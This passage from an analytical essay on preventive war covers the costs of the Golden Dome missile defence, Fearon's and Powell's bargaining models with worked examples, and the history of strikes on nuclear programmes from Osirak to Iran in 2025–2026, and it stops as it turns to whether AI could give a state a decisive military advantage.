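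### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a far more ambitious defence, later named Golden Dome. It is supposed to protect the United States from ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles, including those of Russia and China, and to guarantee that American retaliatory forces survive. The most controversial part is a network of satellites carrying interceptors. The interceptors would hit missiles in the first few minutes of flight, before they release their warheads and decoys.

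The White House first put the cost at $175 billion. The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates that building a system broadly matching the order and running it for 20 years would cost about $1.2 trillion at 2026 prices. Space-based interceptors account for about 60% of that total.

The two estimates may be for different systems. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said in March 2026 that it would cost $185 billion over ten years, and he says outside analysts don't understand its design. CBO asked for briefings, but the Pentagon refused. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Secrecy Poses Challenge for Estimating Costs* quotes David Mosher, CBO's director for national security analysis, as saying that "nobody knows what they're building yet". Guetlein may be right about the analysts, but because of the secrecy,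 outsiders also can't check whether the cheaper system would do what the order promised.

CBO's figures allow a rough cost-exchange calculation. Satellites must fly low to reach a missile in time, so they keep moving past the launch site, and most are out of range at any moment. CBO assumed a network of 7,800 satellites, which could engage only ten targets at once, according to The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome*. Thin air at that height also drags on the satellites, which last about five years. *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* puts the cost of developing, deploying and maintaining the network for 20 years at about $720 billion.

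That is about 780 satellites and $72 billion for each missile the network can engage at one time. If a rival spent as much as $500 million on an extra missile and its silo, the ratio would be about 0.007, and the United States would be spending 144 times as much. The estimate is crude, because the network could engage more missiles if they came hours apart, and each interceptor that worked would stop every warhead on its target missile. But a rival planning a serious attack would launch its missiles together. Unless the Pentagon has found a much cheaper design, the space layer fails Nitze's cost test by a wide margin. It may also fail the survival test, since Russia and China can shoot down satellites in low orbit.

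### The case for Golden Dome

The Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome is the missile defense the US needs* argues that the existing defence is out of date. North Korea may have fifty long-range missiles by 2035, according to one American intelligence projection, and its leaders might not respond to deterrence as others do. China and Russia have added new types of missile. The article repeats the older argument that even an imperfect defence can deter attackers by making them doubt that an attack would succeed. It adds that cheaper launches and better sensors and computers now make a layered defence achievable.

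Lamb and Grego see no prospect of a successful defence against a major Russian or Chinese attack and doubt that the smaller goals are easy. A limited attack meant to coerce the United States could involve a dozen missiles and 60 warheads. A single Russian submarine could launch 16 missiles with about 100 warheads, which is more missiles at once than the space layer in CBO's estimate could engage. Other interceptors would still have a chance to stop the warheads that got past that layer.

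Much of the disagreement is about decoys, which have troubled missile defences since the 1960s. The best reason to put interceptors in space is to hit missiles before they release any decoys, but the satellites are also the most expensive part of the defence. ISS Tracker's *Congressional Budget Office estimates $1.2 trillion price tag for Golden Dome* reports CBO's finding that, even if launches become much cheaper, the main difficulty is the number of satellites and the need to keep replacing them.

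Supporters also point to the many lives that missile defences have saved in recent wars in the Middle East. Those defences mostly stopped shorter-range conventional weapons, and a defence against nuclear weapons has to meet a far higher standard.

The case is stronger for defending bases and cities against drones and conventional cruise missiles. *Why Golden Dome for America*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that Russia launched more than 600 drones and missiles at Ukraine in a single assault in September 2025. Existing American defences against long-range missiles were not designed for such attacks. Defences against drones and cruise missiles would also be less of a threat to Russia's and China's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, so those countries would have less reason to respond.

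### Smaller aims and uncertain money

The Pentagon has since described a more modest start. In September 2026 Guetlein said the first stage, due by 2028, would combine existing weapons to defend against a surprise attack on American leaders or an attack by a country such as North Korea. A second stage, due by 2035, would use new technology such as lasers, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). The Pentagon is still paying companies to develop space-based interceptors and expects flight tests to begin in 2027.

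Congress may not pay for all of Golden Dome, the US missile defence programme. In 2025 it gave missile defence an extra $24 billion through budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass spending by a simple majority. The administration wanted $17.5 billion for Golden Dome in fiscal 2027, nearly all of it through reconciliation. A Senate committee offered $9.4 billion in a regular spending bill, as MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports. *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the committee also warned that relying on reconciliation threatens the programme.

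By late November Congress had not passed the bill. The programme's deputy director said work was continuing with the previous year's money, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). Marcia Smith's *White House Requests Billions for NASA, Golden Dome in Next CR* (2026) reports that within days the White House asked for $5 billion in a temporary spending bill and said production could not continue without it. Both statements could be true if the old money was about to run out.

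### What Russia and China may do

In a joint statement in May 2026, before Congress had decided on Golden Dome, Russia and China called the plan "an obvious threat to strategic stability" and complained that it aims to destroy missiles even "before they are launched", according to The Standard's *Russia and China scold the United States over 'Golden Dome' plans* (2026). The complaint has some basis, because the Atlantic Council's description of the plan includes cyber and electronic weapons that could prevent an attack from being launched. A state is more tempted to strike first if it can disable some of its rival's missiles on the ground and intercept others in flight.

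Official statements are weak evidence of a military response to Golden Dome, because governments often exaggerate their fears to embarrass a rival. The growth of China's arsenal since 2025 is also weak evidence, because China was expanding it well before the order. Stronger evidence would be new decoys, more anti-satellite weapons, or more warheads than China or Russia had already planned.

The first stage would give Russia little reason for any of these responses. China has more to worry about, because fewer of its missiles might survive an attack. But both have to consider the 2035 version too, and new missiles can take a decade or more to develop. They could design countermeasures without deploying them, as the Soviets did in 1987. That would be the cheapest response if Congress stops funding the system, but it makes sense only if they are confident they would notice in time if the funding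 continued.

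## Why might a state attack before a rival gains a decisive advantage?

Countermeasures help a state only if they work and are ready in time. If they fail or come too late, its rival may soon gain a decisive advantage, meaning a lead the state cannot effectively counter. A government that expects to be helpless in three years may therefore attack now, even with a poor chance of winning, because it would have no chance later.

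But a chess player loses nothing extra if an attack fails, while a war can kill millions of people. Both governments know this, so they have good reason to look for a deal.

### Why a deal may fail

War destroys things both sides value, so there should be some peaceful division that both prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked what stops rational governments from agreeing on one. The rising state is still weak and doesn't want to be attacked, so it has a strong reason to offer generous terms.

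One of his answers is that states bluff and hide what they know about their own strength and resolve. The other is the commitment problem, which arises because no court or police force will make the rising state keep a promise to stay generous once it is strong enough to gain by demanding more.

On this account, the two states can fight even if they understand each other perfectly. Fearon argues that the declining state fears the peace terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect the rival to attack later.

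In 1914, for example, German leaders feared the growth of Russian power. Russia could have promised restraint in the Balkans, where its ambitions threatened Germany's ally Austria-Hungary. But once Russia was stronger, it would have been tempted to pursue a more aggressive policy there, and Austria-Hungary would have had to accept it. Fearon thinks the promise would have been so plainly unenforceable that it wasn't worth proposing.

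Better information doesn't solve this problem. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that Britain learned more about Hitler's aims during 1939 and became less willing to accommodate him.

### A worked example

Suppose two states are arguing over something worth 1 a year. Each values next year's benefits at 90% of this year's, so the full stream of benefits is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, or 10 in total. The declining state has a 0.5 chance of winning a war today, but only a 0.1 chance from next year onwards. The winner gets the full stream, and fighting reduces the declining state's benefits by c.

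Attacking today is worth 0.5 × 10 − c, or 5 − c. If the declining state waits, its rival can give it at most the whole stake this year, which is worth 1. After that, the rival will concede only what the declining state could get by fighting, which is 0.1 × 10 − c, or 1 − c. If c is at least 1, that is zero or less, so the rival concedes nothing and waiting is worth at most 1 in total.

Attack therefore pays if 5 − c is more than 1, which means that c must be below 4. The declining state would accept a war that cost it almost four years of everything in dispute. (Fearon's general formula would put the limit at 31, but only by letting the state's later share fall below zero, and a rival can't take more than everything.)

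Now suppose each side loses 2 by fighting, so that war today is worth 3 to each. The declining state would be just as happy with the whole stake this year and about 22% of it every year afterwards. The rival would keep the rest, worth 7, which is far more than it would get from war. But next year the rival could take the remaining 22% as well, and the declining state couldn't stop it. Both can see this, so they fight, even though the deal would have left the rival much better off and the declining state no worse off.

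The limit of 4 assumes that the rival demands as much as it can. Powell instead asks what is the most a rising state could credibly promise to give up. It would never accept less than it could get by fighting, but it might give up everything beyond that. If war would cause both sides equal losses, this lowers the limit in the example to about 1.6. Powell's general rule is that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next exceeds what the two sides save by not fighting.

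### What nuclear retaliation changes

Suppose the rival has nuclear weapons. The declining state counts the loss of its main cities as 100, ten times the value of everything in dispute, and its other losses from the war as 1. A 3% chance of nuclear retaliation raises its expected loss to 1 + 0.03 × 100 = 4, and the attack is no longer worthwhile.

A bigger shift makes little difference. Even if the declining state were certain to win today and certain to lose next year, attacking would be worth 10 − c and waiting 1. The limit on c would rise only to 9, and an 8% chance of retaliation would be enough to raise c that far. A government facing an arsenal it can't reliably destroy would be reckless to assume a lower chance.

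If the declining state's nuclear weapons would survive the shift in power, its rival still couldn't simply take what it wants. Between two states with secure second-strike forces, an advantage is therefore decisive only if it removes the other side's ability to retaliate.

In these figures, the worst a stronger rival can do is take the whole stake. A declining state that expects conquest will run larger risks. Suppose it values being conquered at −50, whether that happens because it loses a war today or because it is helpless next year. Attacking is then worth −20 − c and waiting −44, so the limit on c rises to 24, and the chance of retaliation must reach 23% to remove the incentive to attack.

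In Fearon's account, a declining state fears having to accept worse terms later, rather than being conquered. Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, argue that fear of a later war can also be rational when either side might acquire a new weapon, and that this fear makes war now more likely. Leaders who believe their country's survival is at stake are the hardest to deter, whether or not they are right.

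### How fast, how likely and how lasting

In the example, the declining state's chance of winning falls by 40 percentage points at once. That loss is worth about four years of the stake, but the rival can hand over only one year's worth before the balance changes. If the chance of winning instead fell by five points a year for eight years, each year's loss would be worth about half a year of the stake, and the rival could compensate for it as it happened. In the first year, the rival would have to give up at most 95% of the stake. The declining state would then never gain by attacking, even if war caused no losses, although the balance would end up in the same place.

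The shift also has to be likely enough. Suppose war costs 2 and the shift will come next year or not at all. If it doesn't come, the balance stays even and the declining state can keep expecting 3. Attacking now is better than waiting only if the chance of the shift is above about 26%.

Bas and Coe find that war is more likely when the expected shift in power is large, probable and lasting. They think this partly explains why the United States didn't attack the Soviet Union in the late 1940s to keep its nuclear monopoly, since American leaders expected the Soviets to take much longer than they did to build a bomb. Other accounts stress moral objections or the poor state of American forces, and all of these explanations could be true.

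The attack must also have a decent chance of working. If the declining state's chance of winning today were 0.3 instead of 0.5, the limit on c would fall from 4 to 2. A limited strike on factories or laboratories might harm the attacker much less than a full war would, but the rival can rebuild, so the attacker may have to strike again every few years.

Powell describes another reason to attack, which doesn't require a shift in power. A state may be able to keep up with its rival indefinitely but find the expense crippling. If deterring the rival costs 0.3 a year for ever, or 3 in all, a war that removed the threat for less might look like the better choice.

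### Secret programmes

Economic growth is hard to hide or stop, but a weapons programme is a choice that a government may be able to conceal. Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that if everyone can see the decision to build a weapon, the threat of a preventive attack deters the state from building it, and there is no war. If the state can hide the programme, it may hope to finish the weapon before its rivals can respond. Its rivals know this, so they may attack without conclusive evidence that the programme exists.

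Suppose that a government puts the chance that its rival has a secret programme at 30%, and that war again means a loss of 2. The 30% chance is above the 26% threshold, so the government does better by attacking, even though there is a 70% chance that there is nothing to destroy. A rival with no programme would gain by proving it, but it can't easily prove that nothing is hidden, and it may not want inspectors to see its other defences.

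A state that knows a rival has a weapons programme, but not how far along it is, has a reason to wait. The programme may fail or stall, and war would be as damaging now as later. In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), Bas and Coe conclude that the observing state holds off attacking until the weapon seems imminent. On the figures above, it would wait as long as the chance of completion in the coming year stayed below 26%.

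A state that waits risks letting its rival complete the weapon. If the chance of completion is 10% every year, the state never has enough reason to attack, but its rival has a 41% chance of getting the weapon within five years. In Bas and Coe's model, states can also have crises over how far a programme has got, and can attack programmes that are not close to success. Bas and Coe show that once the weapon exists, neither side wants war, because the two can agree on terms that reflect the new balance of power. The danger of war is therefore greatest just before the programme succeeds.

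They also find that delaying weapons programmes or monitoring them better may encourage states to start them. This is probably because a rival that feels well informed can wait longer before attacking, which makes the early years of a programme safer for the state running it. Sabotage and missile defence can backfire too, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*.

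The two states could also negotiate an end to the programme. In separate work, Bas and Coe argue that a deal is most likely when the programme is rudimentary or seems close to success. A late deal has to be more generous because the state building the weapon has more to give up. If that state expects a late offer, it will refuse an early one and keep building, so the two sides end up bargaining when the danger is greatest.

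### Can the leader make itself less frightening?

A rising state that can't guarantee how it will use its future power may still be able to limit that power. Fearon gives an example from European diplomacy, where a state that gained territory let others make compensating gains so that they had less reason to attack it. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, shows that shifts in power never cause war if states have full information and can bargain over the sources of their power, for example by creating a demilitarised zone or abandoning a weapons programme.

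In the worked example, with war costing 2, the rival could prevent the attack by settling for a 58% chance of winning instead of 90%. It could also slow down and take eight years to reach 90%. Or it could share the gains in advance with a payment worth 3 this year, if it had that much. Promising the same amount spread over ten years would not prevent the attack, because the rival could stop after the first payment.

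Bas and Coe doubt that such transfers can solve the problem when a new weapon would change the balance drastically. The state about to get the weapon might have to give up so much that it endangered its own existence. The weapon would still be coming, so the other side would then ask for more. The recipient may also be the one that can't be trusted. In 1939 Stalin demanded that Finland give up some small islands he thought were necessary to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the two countries went to war.

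Chadefaux's result seems right for capabilities that a state can give up in a way other states can verify. For example, a state can fill its missile silos with concrete in front of inspectors, but it would find it much harder to show that its engineers have stopped working on a design, or that they couldn't resume within a month.

### Preventive and preemptive motives together

A state may also attack preemptively, because it fears an imminent attack, rather than preventively, as in the cases so far. Fearon compares the preemptive motive to the problem of two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back.

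Suppose that each side wins with probability 0.7 if it strikes first and 0.3 if the other does, and that the stake is again worth 10. Each side will then attack unless its peaceful share is worth at least 7 − c. If c is below 2, the two minimum shares add up to more than 10, so no division satisfies both sides.

Powell treats both motives as commitment problems caused by a shift in power. A state that keeps talking instead of striking gives its rival the chance to strike first, which itself shifts power toward the rival. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages alone explain many wars. The European powers of July 1914 believed strongly in attacking first, but they had lived in peace with the same weapons for years. He thinks a first-strike advantage mostly makes other disputes harder to settle.

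A nearly finished missile shield can create both motives at once. In the earlier missile-defence example, 200 of a state's 1,000 warheads survive a first strike and its rival can intercept 180. If the rival will not finish that shield until next year, the state has a preventive motive to destroy its radars or satellites now.

If half the interceptors already work, the state also has a preemptive motive in a crisis. If it fires first, 910 of its warheads get through, but only 110 do if its rival strikes first. The rival can work this out too. It may also expect an attack on its unfinished shield and strike before losing it. Once the shield is complete, the preventive motive fades because it is too late to stop the work, but the preemptive motive remains.

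These reasons to attack apply only if the state has no good countermeasure. Soviet planners who expected to beat Reagan's planned missile shield with decoys and anti-satellite weapons had little reason to risk a war over it.

### Would leaders act on a forecast?

Leaders may not believe that a decisive advantage is coming, and they may fear war more than decline. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, make both points about superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Policymakers have no experience of it and may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not eliminate the rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power to stop work that looks harmless.

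They reply that leaders might still risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if they could see the rival's AI improving explosively. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's commitment problem to the same situation and also sees a significant risk of war.

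The Cuban missile crisis supports only part of this reply, because Kennedy ran a serious risk of war but chose a blockade over an air strike. The objection is also strong while the advantage is still distant, since governments have often misjudged their rivals' weapons. In the example above, a leader who gave the forecast a 20% chance would be right to wait. But doubt protects the rising state only until the evidence improves, and by then there may be no time left to make a deal or slow down.

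The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. The political scientist Jack Levy thinks the preventive motive rarely causes a war by itself, and Fearon reads 1914 in a similar way. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. Their fear of Russia's growth made them much more willing to risk war when a crisis came, but it didn't make them set out to attack Russia that summer.

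## How often have states struck to stop a rival's weapon, and what followed?

A rival's nuclear programme gives a government unusually clear warning that the balance of power is about to shift. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks on nuclear facilities between 1941 and 2007, all in states that did not yet have nuclear weapons. Most happened during wars that had started for other reasons. Surprise raids in peacetime were much rarer, and several governments planned one but decided against it.

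### The American monopoly

The United States had a better chance than any state since to stop a rival from becoming a nuclear power. It alone had atomic bombs until 1949, and for years afterwards it had far more than the Soviet Union. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988), found that talk of preventive war was surprisingly common in the United States between 1945 and 1954. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said in a public speech that the country should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace, but the State Department disowned the speech. In 1953 President Eisenhower wondered privately whether the United States might have a duty to future generations to start a war at the best moment. By the end of 1954, his administration had rejected preventive war in its policy papers.

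*Historical Trends on Preemption*, a study of American policy, argues that advocates of preventive war never got a serious hearing, mainly because Americans had a strong moral aversion to starting wars. Gentile, writing about American planning after 1945, thinks this aversion made leaders cryptic when they favoured striking first. This may be why Trachtenberg found so much more preventive-war thinking in the records than the public debate suggests.

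The United States probably held back for military as well as moral reasons. In May 1949 a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs reported that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. The Soviet army might also have overrun Western Europe in response. Trachtenberg argued that American leaders were cautious in 1950 and 1951, when they felt weak, and took more risks once they had rearmed. But by then the Soviet Union had a growing atomic stockpile.

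### China's bomb in 1964 and 1969

China was a much weaker target. In January 1963 Kennedy's national security adviser told the head of the CIA that Cuba and the Chinese nuclear programme were the two issues foremost in the president's mind. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, by Burr and Richelson, uses declassified documents to trace the options the administration considered. These included bombing, and officials discussed preventive action with Taiwan, according to the National Security Archive (2001). Fuhrmann adds that officials considered using tactical nuclear weapons and sending Taiwanese saboteurs to the mainland.

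In July 1963 Kennedy asked his envoy in Moscow to find out whether the Soviets would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev wasn't interested. Historians disagree about whether Kennedy had a military strike in mind.

Meanwhile, State Department analysts concluded that a Chinese bomb would change less than Kennedy feared. They thought China wanted the bomb partly to deter an attack on its own territory, according to a later National Security Archive briefing. They expected the United States to keep its nuclear superiority even if China built long-range missiles, and to go on facing border wars and revolutionary movements much as before. *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017), in The Diplomat, credits this work with persuading senior officials that existing policy was adequate.

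In September 1964, President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack on China's nuclear plants, and China tested its first bomb the next month. American analysts had expected the bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium, so they had misjudged which plants mattered most. An attack based on their intelligence might have left China still able to build a bomb, with a much stronger reason to build one.

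Five years later the Soviet Union considered the same attack. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought over a river island in March 1969, and in August a Soviet diplomat asked an American official over lunch how Washington would react to a strike on China's nuclear sites. The Americans gave no encouragement. China had tested a hydrogen bomb by then but had few ways of delivering one to a Soviet city. Fuhrmann believes Moscow seriously considered attacking. It may also have wanted word of the threat to reach Beijing, which agreed to border talks that autumn.

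Other governments have come close to striking. Indira Gandhi approved a plan to bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s, but India called off the raid at the last minute, partly because it feared international condemnation. Pakistan considered attacking Indian nuclear sites in the same period. In 1994 the United States was prepared to risk war over North Korea's nuclear programme, as its defence secretary, William Perry, later wrote. Officials also worried about the damage such a war would do, since much of Seoul was in range of North Korean artillery. A diplomatic deal ended the crisis for a time.

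### Osirak, al-Kibar and Stuxnet

In June 1981, Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. France had supplied the reactor for peaceful purposes, and Iraq had placed it under the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites. Israeli leaders did not trust the safeguards. They feared that Saddam Hussein would use the reactor to make plutonium for bombs, and some thought such bombs would threaten Israel's existence.

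In September 2007 Israel bombed another unfinished reactor, at al-Kibar in Syria, which North Korea had helped to build. The Israeli prime minister had first asked President George W. Bush to do it. Bush was sure that his air force could destroy the reactor but expected "severe blowback" from bombing a country without warning. Few leaders condemned the raid. Syria bulldozed the site and did not retaliate. Israel did not admit responsibility until 2018, which probably made it easier for Syria to do nothing.

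A state can also damage a programme without bombing it. Stuxnet, malicious software that researchers discovered in 2010, changed the speed of the centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant while showing the operators normal readings. Most experts attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, though neither has acknowledged it. By outside estimates, it destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. The attack carried little risk of war, but it delayed the programme only briefly because Iran replaced the machines and was soon enriching more uranium than before.

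### Iran since June 2025

On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iran, and on 22 June the United States struck three nuclear sites. The 12 days of attacks destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except possibly one, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had declared that plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June, and IAEA inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started first. Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel network that the attackers hit, but the agency still doesn't know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material.

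The inspectors have also lost track of Iran's uranium. When the bombing began, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg enriched to 60%, close to the 90% needed for a bomb. By the IAEA's usual measure, that is enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that the agency can't verify the location of this uranium or of about 8,600 kg more at lower levels. The strikes, which President Trump said in 2025 had "obliterated" the programme, certainly wrecked much of its equipment, but nobody outside Iran can say what happened to the uranium.

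Iran's dealings with the IAEA's inspectors changed quickly. The agency's November 2026 report, which the Iranian news site Tabnak published as *Text of Rafael Grossi's Report to the Board of Governors and the Security Council* (2026), lists the changes. In July 2025 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on inspection procedures. Iran declared that agreement void on 20 November, the day the agency's board demanded regular reports on its uranium.

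The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. Trump said the main aim was to stop Iran from building a nuclear weapon. This war also hit nuclear facilities (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). The intense fighting wound down in April without an agreement on Iran's nuclear programme. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. By November Iran was arguing that it need not accept full monitoring while the United States threatened to attack it. Iran has let inspectors into its Bushehr power plant but has told them nothing about the state of its other declared facilities. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling".

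Iran may be hiding a weapons programme, or it may be withholding information that would help its enemies choose targets. It has complained that the United States and Israel use the inspectors' legal authority as cover for attacks, and IAEA findings against Iran did precede both wars. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) points out that a failure to verify the uranium is not evidence that Iran has diverted it to weapons. But before June 2025 inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily. The attackers have destroyed most of the machines they knew about. They have also lost their best source of information about everything else, and that uncertainty gives them a reason to strike again.

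### Counting the cases

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear facilities in a state without nuclear weapons. Attacks were more likely if the two states had fought before or had divergent foreign policy interests, or if the target was highly autocratic. Neither the prospect of military retaliation nor fear of condemnation seemed to deter attackers.

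This is hard to reconcile with the individual cases. Fuhrmann writes that the likely military consequences helped keep the United States from bombing China and North Korea, and that fear of condemnation helped restrain India. He acknowledges that many of these considerations had no statistically significant effect. This may be because general measures of military strength miss the particular danger that worried leaders, such as artillery near Seoul. There are also few cases, so failing to find an effect is only weak evidence that none exists.

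The choice of cases matters too. Historians can learn that a government considered an attack only if it opened its archives or someone talked, so the data probably miss some secret plans. The data also include wartime raids, some of which had mixed motives. Iraq, for example, bombed the unfinished Bushehr plant during its war with Iran as part of a wider campaign against economic targets. FORRT's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, an entry in a register of repeated studies, records that other researchers got the same result for past violent conflict. But they used the original data and code, so they confirmed the calculation but not how the cases were classified.

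Preemptive wars appear to be very rare. Dan Reiter's *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995) examined 67 wars between states since 1816 and found only three that were preemptive: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and the Six-Day War of 1967. He counted a war as preemptive only if the attacker struck mainly because it expected to be attacked soon. Reiter thought that leaders often hold back because of the political damage they would suffer by firing first. In October 1973, for instance, Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, learned that an attack was coming within hours but ruled out a preemptive strike, partly for fear of losing American support.

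*Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* gives a much higher figure because it also counts preventive wars. Its best estimate is that about 23 of 79 major wars since Napoleon (29%) were preemptive or preventive. Stricter coding could lower the count to 15 (19%) and looser coding could raise it to 26 (33%), because most wars have several causes and someone has to decide which was the main one.

Even Reiter's low figure is less reassuring than it looks, because three out of 67 is the share of wars that were preemptive. A leader in a crisis wants to know how often two frightened states end up fighting, and to calculate that, researchers would also need to count the crises that ended peacefully.

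### Did the strikes buy time?

Supporters of the Osirak raid argue that it deprived Iraq of its easiest route to plutonium. Iraq had to enrich uranium instead, and it still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. The coalition that drove it out might have hesitated to fight a nuclear power.

Using new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* that Iraq had no secret weapons programme before the raid and started one because of it. The programme was slow and badly run, yet within a decade Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* reports that Saddam committed to a tenfold increase in scientists and money at Tuwaitha, the country's main nuclear centre.

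Critics also doubt that the reactor was very dangerous. It was poorly suited to making plutonium, and if Iraq had broken the rules, its suppliers would probably have cut off the fuel. But Saddam was at war with Iran and might well have started a weapons programme eventually even without an Israeli attack.

Both sides could be right, depending on how far ahead one looks. Suppose that without a raid there is a 30% chance that Iraq tries to build a bomb, and that building one takes eight years. After a raid, the chance rises to 90%, but the work takes twelve years. Ten years later, the raid has cut the chance that Iraq has a bomb from 30% to zero, but after fifteen years it has raised that chance from 30% to 90%. Iraq never completed its bomb because of events Israel could not have counted on in 1981. The Gulf War brought more bombing and then inspectors, who found and dismantled much of what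 the bombers had missed.

The Syrian raid looks like a clearer success. Syria had no second route to a bomb, and no strong evidence has emerged that it tried to rebuild. In 2014 the Islamic State captured the area around the destroyed reactor, which might otherwise have been running by then.

Of 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007, those made in peacetime seem to have caused modest delays. Wartime raids achieved less, because attackers often missed or did not know where the important facilities were. In 1943, for example, Allied bombers set back heavy-water production in occupied Norway by only a few months. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that a strike can halt a programme temporarily but also drive it underground and give the attacker a false sense of security.

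The raids that caused the most delay came long before the target was close to a bomb. Iraq and Syria each depended on a single reactor, while Iran had half a dozen important sites even before 2025. Bas and Coe's model implies that a government should wait until the weapon seems imminent, but by then the target may have several plants, trained engineers and a hidden stockpile. Striking earlier, however, makes it much harder to show that the attack was necessary.

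Past raids are also a poor guide to how well the next one would work, because states choose their targets. Suppose an attack would succeed 80% of the time against 20 small, exposed nuclear programmes and 20% of the time against 80 others. If governments attack only the easy ones, the record will show an 80% success rate, although attacking all 100 would succeed only 32% of the time. The record on retaliation is skewed in the same way. Syria did not retaliate in 2007, but Israel might not have attacked a country that it expected to respond with thousands of missiles.

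The selection can also make raids look more counterproductive than they are. States tend to attack the programmes that frighten them most, and the leaders of those programmes may be unusually determined to get a bomb. If those leaders work harder after an attack, the attack may not be the reason.

### When the rival already has the bomb

Some governments have considered preventive strikes on states that have nuclear weapons, including the Soviet Union in 1969, although Waltz thought such strikes were "hard to imagine". Libya wanted to bomb Israel's Dimona nuclear plant after the Osirak raid but could not find a partner. Iraq fired missiles at Dimona in 1991, when it was already at war, but they landed far from the plant. Ukraine's drones hit Russian long-range bombers in June 2025, but Russia was using those bombers to attack Ukraine with conventional missiles and had many other ways to deliver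 nuclear weapons.

No state has launched a surprise attack in peacetime to disarm a nuclear-armed rival. This fits the view that the threat of nuclear retaliation deters preventive war. Fuhrmann and Kreps found that the threat of retaliation does not deter attackers, but they studied only targets without nuclear weapons, so their finding is not evidence against this view. However, states have rarely been seriously tempted to launch such an attack. Besides the Soviet and Libyan cases, Fuhrmann mentions only American calls for strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s. Even if each of these three cases had a one-in-five chance of leading to an attack, there would be about a 50% chance that none of them did.

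States are probably most tempted to attack a rival's arsenal while it is still small. But in 1969 the Soviet Union could not be sure of destroying even the few weapons that China could deliver. An attacker would have much less hope of destroying a large, well-hidden arsenal.

A state might instead attack only its rival's next weapon, such as a missile or an AI system, and leave the nuclear arsenal alone. That would be easier, but the rival would keep all its means of retaliation. The closest precedent is a covert effort that the New York Times reported in 2017. According to the paper, President Obama ordered more cyber and electronic attacks on North Korea's missile tests in 2014, when North Korea already had nuclear weapons. Many of the tests failed, though poor engineering may explain that. North Korea did not start a war over the attacks, and by the end of 2017 it had tested missiles that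 could probably reach the American mainland.

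## Could AI give one state a decisive military advantage?

A state that fails to stop a rival's new missile can usually still deter the rival from using it. If AI could leave the state with no effective way to respond, it would have much more reason to attack the rival's AI programme.

People have suggested two ways AI could give one state a decisive military advantage. It could defeat nuclear retaliation by finding the weapons meant to survive a first strike, shooting them down in flight or cutting them off from their commanders. Or superintelligence could speed up all military research so much that rivals never catch up. But a state could lead in every field of research and still be unable to protect its cities from a few surviving missiles. Faster research is therefore unlikely to be decisive against a nuclear power unless it also produces a way to stop retaliation.

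### Finding the hidden weapons

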